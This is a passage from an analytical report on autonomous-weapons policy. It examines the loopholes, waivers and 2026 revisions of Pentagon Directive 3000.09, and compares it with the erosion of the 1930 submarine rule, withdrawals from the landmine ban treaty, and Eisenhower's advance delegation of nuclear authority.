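If the three officials approve the drone, later versions need a new review only when their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Each software change still requires testing. But if engineers update the drone every few weeks, small changes could add up to a very different weapon without any single one requiring a new review.

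A waiver is the most open way to bypass the senior review. Any of the four under secretaries and military leaders involved can ask the deputy secretary for one in a case of urgent military need. The directive does not define that term or set a time limit on waivers. Under a waiver, the drone's designers would still have to allow appropriate human judgement, but no senior official would have verified that they had.

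Finally, the army could move the choice of target out of the drone. A program at headquarters combines images from many sensors and recommends a tank, an officer approves, and the drone flies to that tank. The drone is semi-autonomous again, because a person selected its target. The program at headquarters may not be a weapon system, in which case the directive would not apply to it. Nobody in the senior review would ask whether the officer had ten seconds or an hour to consider the recommendation.

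The service that wants the drone is also the first to decide whether the drone needs review. Acquisition rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt. The working group can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks.

### How often officials have used the review

Apparently nobody used the review in its first ten years. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* said that no weapon had been required to go through it by March 2019. In 2022, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022). He still credited the policy with a strong commitment to human judgement.

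Breaking Defense took the 2019 statement to mean that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review, or any that did had received a waiver. Programme managers may also have designed their weapons to avoid review. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told the publication that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask. That gave managers good reason to have an operator select the targets if doing so would avoid a review. In that case the rule would have preserved human judgement without a review, but there is no public evidence of how often this happened.

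The 2023 revision made the process easier to use. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought it would give commanders and project managers a "green light", because they would know what criteria to satisfy. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint". The Congressional Research Service had made clear in September 2022 that the earlier version was not one either.

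Officials stopped answering questions about the review at about the same time. In August 2023, a senior defence expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the process had started but that the details were "not unclassified". A month later, a spokesperson told the outlet that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, and gave no reason. The department may have begun to review real weapons and wanted to hide their capabilities. But without answers, outsiders cannot learn how many weapons the officials approved, sent back or excused.

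Congress has required more reporting on the directive and its use. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports until the end of 2029, listing each lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved or that has received a waiver, with dates. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* also requires notice within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. The deputy secretary can still grant waivers, but the committees would be able to see if this became routine.

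The directive's history up to 2022 is therefore weak evidence that the rule is durable. The text lasted a decade, but as far as the public record shows, no official in that time had to choose between the review and a weapon that commanders urgently wanted.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy under the department's secondary name, the Department of War. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the memo went beyond accelerating the use of AI and "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement.

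The text of the memo from the Department of War (2026) does not support that claim. In its six pages, Hegseth does not cancel, amend or mention Directive 3000.09, or refer to its judgement standard. When the Congressional Research Service updated its briefing on 26 March, it still described the 2023 directive as American policy. The memo has a classified annex, which could in principle differ. But Trump's order in June to update the directive would make little sense if Hegseth had already abolished its central requirement.

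Human Rights Watch has a better case about the direction of policy. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told commanders to treat risk trade-offs as if the country were at war. He also demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI, which Anthropic refused to do.

Two of his instructions could weaken the directive without changing its text. One created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Senior review appears to be such a requirement, because it comes from a departmental directive rather than an act of Congress. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive it, and only for urgent military need. The board's authority has no such condition, and the board reports to the under secretary for research and engineering,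 one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. It is unclear from the memo whether the board can waive a senior review, and there is no public evidence that it has tried.

The other instruction required the department's chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. That guidance includes the department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the directive requires AI in weapons to follow and which supplies the directive's definition of "robust AI". If officials rewrote the Pathway, they would change what the directive requires of a weapon without editing the directive itself.

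### Targeting doctrine and targeting software

The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine, which guides commanders and their staffs in choosing targets. The doctrine applies to people who approve targets on the advice of software, whom the senior review mostly does not cover. The new text is internal, and the public knows of it through the press. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Chinese-language item from a Russian state outlet, relays a Western report of June 2026. According to that report, the doctrine affirms that people initiate actions under the present rules but foresees a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. The report adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress might require fully autonomous systems. A Joint Staff spokesperson replied that the revision came from years of study and drew on lessons from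 a range of situations.

Sputnik has an interest in making American forces look reckless, and its translation does not reliably show whether the original text calls for someone to control the AI or only to monitor it. If the account is broadly right, the doctrine anticipates a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and gives rivalry as one reason, but does not yet authorise the move. Planners who expect it may still begin to buy equipment and train staff for it.

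*Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions, although the important choices are moving into the programs that direct them. A program that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike can "select and engage" in the directive's sense. CSIS therefore wants the definition to cover any agent that can do so without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as software elsewhere.

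This would close part of the gap that the imagined drone exposed. If the headquarters program could order a strike by itself, the army would have to submit both the program and the drone for senior review. But CSIS keeps the condition that the system acts without further human intervention. The program therefore stays outside the definition as long as an officer clicks to approve each strike, however little the officer knows about the target. A wider definition would not cover nominal approval, which is probably the easier way for a service to gain speed.

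CSIS wants American forces to experiment with autonomy soon, and does not intend the change to slow anything down. It warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because, it says, Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Elsewhere in the same analysis, CSIS finds that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. The second claim is more cautious and gives less reason to hurry.

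### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave Hegseth 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of the directive after that. It also directed agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and restricted the control that AI vendors can keep over their products.

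The memorandum justifies faster adoption partly by asserting that competitors have used AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". In 2016 Bob Work had said that the United States would have to think again if a competitor were more willing to delegate authority to machines. Ten years later, a president treated that condition as met. The memorandum gives no evidence for this, though some may be classified.

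The memorandum's instructions for the new directive leave open whether it will keep the judgement standard. The update must ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The phrase "human judgment" does not appear. The chain of command is the line of people through whom lawful orders pass, so a fully autonomous weapon could respect it if a commander had ordered the weapon's use. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct them as needed. That is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. However, the memorandum also requires rigorous testing, holds commanders responsible at every level, and does not forbid Hegseth to keep the 2012 phrase.

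Yearly reviews would make the rule easier to change. Under the ten-year cycle, an official who wanted a narrower rule had to reopen a settled text. With yearly reviews, officials could revise the text each year in response to the latest report of what China or Russia has built. They could also correct a loophole within months. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, gave a practical reason for frequent reviews in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He predicted that any policy on AI would be outdated after six months and wanted the discussion to take account of what adversaries were doing.

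Horowitz is less worried. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. The text supports his first point, and a rule that can accommodate new weapons gives officials less reason to repeal it. But the same flexibility lets them decide that less and less judgement is appropriate. His point about reliability is stronger, provided that commanders have good information about how the weapons fail.

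Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat on the other side of the argument, doubted that they would have it after so quick a rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would offset the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. He appealed mainly to military self-interest, warning that hastily fielded weapons might kill American troops and that the United States could lose its bases or its right to fly in an ally's territory after an accident there. An enemy that understood this might manipulate a weapon into causing such an accident. In the terms of the two-state game, he was arguing that the cost of accidents is higher than the department assumes. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that he wanted answers by 26 June. When NOTUS interviewed him the week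 after he wrote, he said he had heard nothing back.

The department replied publicly that nothing essential was at risk. An official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under Directive 3000.09, an operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities.

The directive contains no such guarantee, and its senior review exists to approve weapons that act without a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in a note of 13 March that the requirement for human judgement "does not mean that such systems are operating with a human in the loop". The official's statement is defensible only if "in the loop" includes the earlier decision to deploy the weapon, but almost any weapon would meet that definition.

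The claim about the past is even weaker. Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the 2023 text, pointed out that American forces had worked with autonomous weapons for decades, and named the Aegis and Phalanx ship defences. If officials start describing every decision to deploy a weapon as having a human in the loop, the public could keep hearing a strict assurance while the forces apply a much looser rule.

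### The attempt to put the standard into law

Congress could make the standard law, so that the department could no longer change it alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. The draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, and would write the existing review process into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). These provisions largely follow the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill from the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted that bill's language into its base text.

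A statute would be harder to undo than the directive. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that do not come from statute, so it could not waive the review if a law required it. A later secretary also could not drop the standard in a yearly update. Horowitz, though confident in the military, told NOTUS that a law placing people at the centre of decisions about force was a good example of where Congress could make a difference.

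The draft also specifies some of what "appropriate" means. As Liang summarises it, human operators must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms must let them take manual control. The weapon must send operators enough data to monitor it, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place.

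These conditions could prove stricter than the directive, which allows weapons that nobody supervises once they are operating. Read literally, a duty to permit supervision and manual control would rule out a drone that keeps searching for targets after the enemy jams its communications link, even though operating under jamming is a main reason for wanting autonomy. The services would therefore have a strong incentive to ask for a narrower reading. The bill specifies what the equipment must make possible, but NOTUS observes that it does not detail what human judgement would look like, and it leaves open how carefully a person must think.

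In its clearest prohibition, the draft categorically forbids the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft's ban does not cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. A president could therefore make the final decision personally while relying on AI to choose the targets.

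In the same draft, the committee nonetheless largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Senators from both parties evidently thought they could support the race and fix the rule at the same time. The House Armed Services Committee's more deferential version, approved on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves most of the answers to the department. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage.

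### Past the September deadline

In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still arguing about what the update should contain, and favoured revising the existing definitions over replacing them. The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, and no public report of a new directive had appeared by early December. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued a directive that the department has not released. If he issued one, the 2024 law requires him to describe and explain the changes to the defence committees, so some members of Congress would know.

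Meanwhile, the forces that the directive governs kept growing. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach a first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation they want, they expect the secretary to delegate whatever authority he can.

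The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which coordinates much of this work, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS puts the request for fiscal 2027 at roughly $54 billion. The Pentagon's request for the same year would cut the budget of its operational testing office by two thirds, according to Liang. That office approves the test plans for major autonomous weapons and evaluates whether those weapons have met the standard for realistic trials. If Congress agrees to the cut, the office will have fewer people to examine many more weapons, although the directive still requires rigorous testing.

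## Treaty rules under pressure: submarines and landmines

Unlike Directive 3000.09, the submarine rules of the 1930s have been through a war between major powers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has also put the treaty against anti-personnel landmines under strain. States promised in the submarine rules to carry out a check before killing, and most of them gave up anti-personnel landmines, which kill without one.

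### The submarine rule of 1930

German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, which helped bring the United States into the war. Afterwards the naval powers tried to stop the practice with a 1922 treaty that would have punished offenders as if they were pirates, but it never took effect because France did not ratify it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a similar rule without the penalties. A German defence lawyer later pointed this out at Nuremberg, according to Harvard Law School's trial transcript.

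*Submarine and Place of Safety* reprints the rule, Article 22 of the treaty. A submarine had to follow the same law as a surface warship. It could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea and weather allowed it and land or another ship was close enough. The rule made exceptions for a ship that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted "visit or search", in which a warship's crew boarded a merchant ship to check its identity and cargo.

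Most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. A protocol of November 1936 repeated it word for word and invited other states to join, and Germany did. The protocol has 53 parties, according to *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu.

A human was always in the loop on a submarine because the captain decided when to fire. The rule required him to find out and do certain things first. To do them, he had to surface and stay there while the other ship's crew left it, and one shell from a hidden gun could sink the submarine. He also had nowhere to put the crew. According to a 1932 U.S. Naval Institute article, an ordinary submarine alone in the open sea cannot provide a place of safety and is hardly safe for its own men. In mid-ocean, obeying the rule usually meant letting the ship go.

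### Germany's orders, September 1939 to January 1940

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* notes that Germany's prewar prize ordinance, the navy's code for dealing with merchant ships, contained the London limits. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, testified that he had trained his crews under this code. Prosecutors at Nuremberg argued that Germany had ignored the limits from 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war. That day a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than a hundred people. But the submarine's captain had apparently mistaken the liner for an armed warship, and Germany responded by forbidding attacks on passenger ships. The rule therefore seems to have had some force at first.

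It lost that force through a series of orders. Most of the orders in the table are from the Nuremberg tribunal's judgment, reproduced on the history site PHDN, and the order against rescue is from nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021).

| Date | Order or notice | Effect on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the war | Attack ships in convoy, ships that refuse to stop and ships that use their radio on sighting a submarine | A radio message counts as resistance |
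| 21 September 1939 | Attack any ship, neutral or not, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel | Appearance replaces identification |
| 17 October 1939 | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning | Expected resistance replaces actual resistance |
| 24 November 1939 | Public warning that neutral ships near Britain and France can no longer count on safety | Neutrals bear the risk of mistakes |
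| December 1939 | Rescue nobody from ships that submarines sink | The duty to the crew disappears |
| 1 January 1940 | Attack all Greek merchant ships around Britain, and all ships in part of the Bristol Channel | Nationality or location is enough |
| 6 January 1940 | Attack all ships in a defined part of the North Sea | Location is enough |
| 18 January 1940 | Sink ships without warning near enemy coasts wherever Germany could blame mines, sparing those of four neutral powers | Secrecy hides the breach |

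The process took four and a half months, and Germany never renounced the protocol. German officials mainly stretched the two exceptions. Article 22 allowed an attack on a ship that resisted. By October, Dönitz was treating every British merchant ship as one that would resist, so his captains no longer had to observe what a particular ship did. By January, in some waters, they did not need to know whose ship it was.

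British conduct gave Dönitz a real argument. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio, and announced on 1 October 1939 that it had ordered them to ram submarines if they could. Each precaution was sensible, but together they made the rule much more dangerous to obey, because a submarine captain who surfaced to question such a ship risked his crew. The tribunal partly accepted this argument and declined to hold Dönitz guilty for his campaign against armed British merchant ships.

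The argument does not cover neutral ships or explain the secrecy. Harvard Law School's *Transcript for IMT* (1946) records defence counsel telling the court in July 1946 that Germany meant to leave the enemy unsure which weapon had caused his losses. Repeated-game theory predicts that rules are weak when a breach can look like an accident, because such a breach is hard to punish. The exceptions to the January order also fit this prediction. Germany spared American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships, whose governments it had the most reason not to provoke, and listed Greek ships for attack.

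Dönitz's order against rescue contradicted the rest of the rule. It began, "Do not rescue any men; do not take them along," in the translation that the Robert H. Jackson Center quotes. Dönitz added that the weather and the distance to land did not matter, although Article 22 required captains to consider both. He repeated the ban in September 1942, after an American aircraft bombed a submarine that was towing lifeboats from the liner *Laconia*.

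### The American order and the Nuremberg judgment

The United States dropped the rule faster than Germany had. On 7 December 1941, hours after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the chief of naval operations ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". He did not wait to see how Japan treated American merchant ships. According to *Du Protocole de Londres au Laconia-Befehl*, on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, Navy lawyers had already accepted that such a campaign would violate the 1936 protocol and had prepared justifications, including necessity and reprisal. The decision was fast partly because of that preparation.

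At Nuremberg, Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, and put them in evidence on 2 July 1946. Nimitz confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare from its first day in the war. He also said that American submarines did not generally rescue enemy survivors if doing so put the submarine in additional danger or interfered with its mission.

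The judges still upheld the rule. Dönitz's side had argued that a submarine's own security came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges answered, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit." A captain who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass. They found Dönitz guilty of violating the protocol by sinking neutral ships in the zones and by forbidding rescue. But they based his ten-year sentence entirely on other crimes, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

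So the protocol survived, and lagen.nu still lists it as in force. The judgment also held that practical difficulty does not cancel the duty. But there was no longer any expectation of punishment when both sides break the rule. Britain and the United States had each followed or anticipated a rival's breach, and a tribunal whose judges came from the victorious powers could hardly punish a German admiral for doing what their own navies had done.

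### Legro's test of three restraints

The submarine rule failed despite its precise text, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro asked whether that was typical. He compared three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrain before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of poison gas. All three had military value. If restraint depends on clear and widely accepted rules, the submarine rule should have held up well. The restraint on city bombing should have failed first, because governments had never adopted the air-war rules drafted in 1923. Gas was somewhere between the two. A 1925 protocol prohibited its use, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had used gas in Ethiopia.

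In the Second World War, restraint in submarine warfare collapsed within months. City bombing began more slowly, then grew to an enormous scale. The main powers in Europe never used gas against each other on the battlefield, although they had stockpiles and expected to need them.

Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning an armed force's settled belief about how it should fight. The German navy expected its submarines to win by sinking merchant ships. British admirals relied on battleships, treated submarines as support for the fleet, and kept to the restrictions longer. The positions were reversed in the air, where Britain's air force had organised itself around long-range bombing and began raids on German industry in May 1940, while the German air force had trained mostly to support the army. Neither country's army had made gas part of how it planned to fight.

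Mistakes occurred in all three kinds of warfare, and Legro found that commanders dismissed some but treated others as a reason to escalate. Culture helps explain the difference, because a service that already wanted to use a weapon was more likely to see a mistake as the end of restraint.

Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why restraint held for gas, since both sides also had bombers and restraint over cities still failed. The American case is harder to square with Legro's emphasis on culture. Theatrum Belli reports that the navy's prewar planners gave submarines a leading part in strangling Japan's economy but considered unrestricted warfare only as a last resort. Yet unrestricted warfare became the first order of the war. Within an afternoon, Pearl Harbor had evidently changed what the navy was willing to do, whatever its habits had been. Legro's comparison covers only three kinds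 of warfare, a few countries and one war, so it cannot settle how much culture matters. It is better evidence that a clear, widely accepted rule can be the first to fail if a service has built its plans around breaking it.

### A weapon with no decision at the moment of killing

An anti-personnel mine explodes because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", in the definition quoted by FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, from a Quaker lobbying group in Washington. A soldier decides where to bury it. After that nobody decides anything, and the mine will kill an enemy scout, a farmer or a child who steps on it twenty years later. In the terms used for autonomous weapons, the human judgement is all in advance and has no expiry date. (Directive 3000.09 excludes mines from its scope.)

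The ban covers mines that the victim sets off, as Abramson (2026) explains in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. A soldier may therefore place a directional charge beside a path and fire it by hand on seeing an enemy, but may not connect the same charge to a tripwire, which would set it off without a person deciding to fire.

Negotiators first tried to restrict mines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum that later took up autonomous weapons, but got only modest limits. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come to Ottawa fourteen months later and sign a complete ban, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. 122 countries signed it on 3 and 4 December 1997, and it took effect in March 1999. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel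 mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they cannot attach reservations.

The ban worked well for about 25 years. Global Rift, relying on the campaigners' annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines. The ban also influenced countries that hadn't joined. The United States never did, but Abramson finds only one American use of such mines after the treaty took effect, in Afghanistan in 2002. Russia and China also stayed out, but this mattered little to most members until 2022.

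### Five withdrawals and a suspension

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine ban treaty. In a joint statement they cited a significant increase in threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus, according to *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* (Liang, 2025). Finland's prime minister followed in April, and all five governments gave formal notice between late June and August. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025. Brussels Signal (2025) gives 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland and 20 February for Poland.

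The Baltic states joined the landmine ban treaty between 2003 and 2005, and Poland and Finland joined in 2012, so their commitments lasted between 13 and 22 years. Each country left less than a year after its ministers decided to withdraw. Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that all five cited the greater military danger from Russia. None of them was at war, but they argued that they might have to fight Russia, which had a much larger army and had never accepted the ban.

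The treaty's exit rule may have encouraged them to withdraw early. Withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. Drafters wanted the ban to hold in war, when armies most want mines. But a government that expects an invasion can see that it must leave before the war starts.

Ukraine had already lost that option. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the treaty for the duration of the war. Its foreign ministry argued that Russia's massive use of mines gave "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The treaty has no provision for suspension, and *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) calls the attempt unlawful. The other members also rejected it at a meeting in Geneva that December, which Ukraine did not attend.

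Ukraine had probably changed its practice before the announcement. According to UN Peacekeeping, the report found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025. If these findings are right, Ukraine broke the rule while under attack and looked for a legal basis afterwards, whereas its neighbours changed the law first. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to make mines again, which is still some way short of laying them.

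### American policy since 2014

The United States was never bound by the treaty, so its restraint depended on presidential policy, which presidents changed repeatedly. In June 2014 Barack Obama's administration said it would produce no new antipersonnel mines and aimed to join the treaty eventually. Just Security quotes Senator Patrick Leahy, a leading supporter of the ban, as saying the policy made official what had been informal practice for a decade and a half.

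Trump lifted Obama's restrictions on anti-personnel landmines on 31 January 2020. Commanders could now use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time, anywhere in the world in "exceptional circumstances". Asked what counted as exceptional, a defence official replied that "war is exceptional". The White House said Obama's restrictions could put American forces "at a severe disadvantage" in a conflict, according to AFP's *Trump lifts US restrictions on anti-personnel landmines* (2020).

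Joe Biden restored most of the limits in June 2022, with an exception for the defence of South Korea. But in November 2024 his administration agreed to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, and it approved a second shipment twelve days later, according to the Stimson Center. Biden's officials called this a "limited exception".

Hegseth cancelled the 2022 limits on 2 December 2025. His memo, published by the Department of War (2025), presents mines as a way to hold off a larger enemy with fewer troops. It removes geographical limits and lets combatant commanders approve non-persistent mines in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", provided they notify the secretary afterwards. He ordered a new permanent policy within 90 days, so it was due by early March 2026, but FCNL still treats the December memo as current policy.

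The memo keeps some restraints. All mines must be built to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a backup that disables them if that fails. Hegseth also encourages the services to look at systems that soldiers can switch on when a threat appears and off when it has passed, which would restore part of the human decision that a mine lacks. Other technology is reducing human involvement. In May 2026 the US Army tested a driverless truck that can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres, and Sampson (2026) reports in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* that it laid two minefields without human assistance. A person presumably still chose where to lay the mines, but that may soon be the only step that involves one.

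Obama's landmine policy lasted five and a half years, Trump's first one about two and a half, and Biden's three and a half. Directive 3000.09 kept its central phrase through the same changes of president. Each administration had a reason to reopen the landmine policy because it prohibited weapons that commanders might want. The directive prohibited none, which is a likelier explanation for its survival than presidents caring more about human judgement than about mines.

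### The members that stayed

The landmine treaty appears to have mostly held. Membership fell from 166 to 162 while five countries left, so at least one must have joined. The withdrawals did not lead to a general exit. The mine-clearance charity MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that clearance teams cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. At the December 2025 meeting, the remaining members expressed "regret" over the withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak.

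Although these figures are good evidence that the ban is still in effect, they are a weak test of how it performs under pressure, because most of the 162 members have no enemy likely to invade. A fairer test is to look at the seven members that shared a land border with Russia and regarded it as a threat. Five have left, Ukraine claims to have suspended its obligations, and only Norway has stayed in and kept to the ban. Norway's border is short and remote, which may make mines less useful there, but its choice shows that fear of Russia did not by itself determine whether a member kept to the ban.

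Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that landmines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020. Most of the mines had no connection to the five withdrawals.

### From ships and mines to a rule about judgement

The submarine rule is the closer parallel, because it left the weapon legal and regulated how people used it. It failed as captains went from judging individual ships to judging classes of ships, and then whole areas of sea. A commander who approves a type of target and an area of ten square kilometres for a drone has made a similar shift. But the January 1940 orders let captains sink anything in a zone, while the commander of a lawful drone attack must still expect the machine to tell a tank from a bus.

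The comparison is too gloomy in one respect. Submarine crews who obeyed Article 22 risked their lives and usually lost the target, while an officer who spends another thirty seconds on a drone's video feed often risks neither. The parallel is strongest when jamming cuts the link, because the operator cannot carry out the check and must either call off the attack or break the rule. The Nuremberg judges described the same choice for submarines, and three navies that faced it during the Second World War all eventually attacked.

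In another respect it is too hopeful, because a hasty approval is harder to prove than a sinking without warning. Survivors of a sinking can testify that nobody warned them, while a hasty approval leaves at most a time stamp in a computer that belongs to the side under suspicion.

The landmine ban is a weaker guide to how long a judgement rule would last, and probably an optimistic one. Governments gave up a cheap, old weapon that many officers thought they could replace, whereas the Pentagon wants tens of billions of dollars for autonomous weapons. Members of the ban also destroyed their stocks, so a state that changes its mind must give notice, find a manufacturer and wait, while a state that wants to remove a human approval step may need only to change a setting. The ban is clear enough that no state could plausibly lay mines and claim to be complying, so every withdrawal has a date, a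 stated reason and a list of critics. A government bound only to "appropriate" judgement would have little need to withdraw, because it could more easily claim to be complying.

If Legro is right about culture, the wording of such a rule matters less than what the armed forces buy, practise and reward. Horowitz's point that commanders dislike losing control of their weapons is a claim about culture, and that dislike would favour restraint for as long as it lasts. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change that. Its officers would build their careers on autonomous weapons, much as Dönitz built his on submarines, and would have the most to lose from a rule requiring a human decision before those weapons could fire.

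## Advance permission to fire: nuclear weapons and air defence

A government can keep a rule that a person must decide whether to fire and still respond faster, if it lets that person decide earlier. The United States did this with nuclear weapons from the 1950s and with air defences from about 1980. In both cases officials kept describing the decision as a human one, which was accurate, although the person was often deciding about a kind of attack that had not happened yet.

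### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

Under American policy, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. Officers advise the president and carry out the order, but the power to give it does not pass down the military chain of command, according to a report summarised in President and the Bomb's *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*. It is therefore unclear who could order retaliation if an attack killed or disabled the president and all seventeen successors.

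Since at least 1956, the written policy has allowed the President to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance. Under that year's statement of national security policy, reproduced in President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*, the armed forces would use nuclear weapons "as authorized by the President", who would also determine any authorisation "given in advance".

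President Dwight Eisenhower gave several. Burr (2001), who edits declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, shows that he began with nuclear weapons for defending American airspace. On 22 May 1957 he approved a broader authorisation, and officials spent the next three years turning it into instructions for a few top commanders, including the heads of American forces in Europe and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers. If there was no time or no means to reach the president, these commanders could use nuclear weapons in any of four situations:

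- A submarine launched missiles at the United States.
- Enemy missiles or aircraft attacked a major American force.
- Soviet or Chinese forces made a major assault on foreign territory that major American forces occupied.
- The United States itself came under nuclear attack.

The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a stand-in. But the third situation did not require the enemy to have used nuclear weapons, so if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war himself.

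Eisenhower worried about this and repeatedly tightened the drafts. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven people to read the text. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they understood the letter and spirit of the instructions. *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, contains a heavily redacted version of the instructions for Strategic Air Command. They apply if officers have authenticated a nuclear attack on the United States by procedures the president had approved and cannot communicate with the Joint Chiefs.

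A commander who used this authority would still have had to judge whether the attack was real, whether it was big enough and whether the president could not be reached. The instructions therefore left more to human judgement than Germany's orders of January 1940, which let submarine captains sink any ship in a zone. But the instructions moved that judgement from an elected president to a general, and very few people knew this.

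### What later presidents kept

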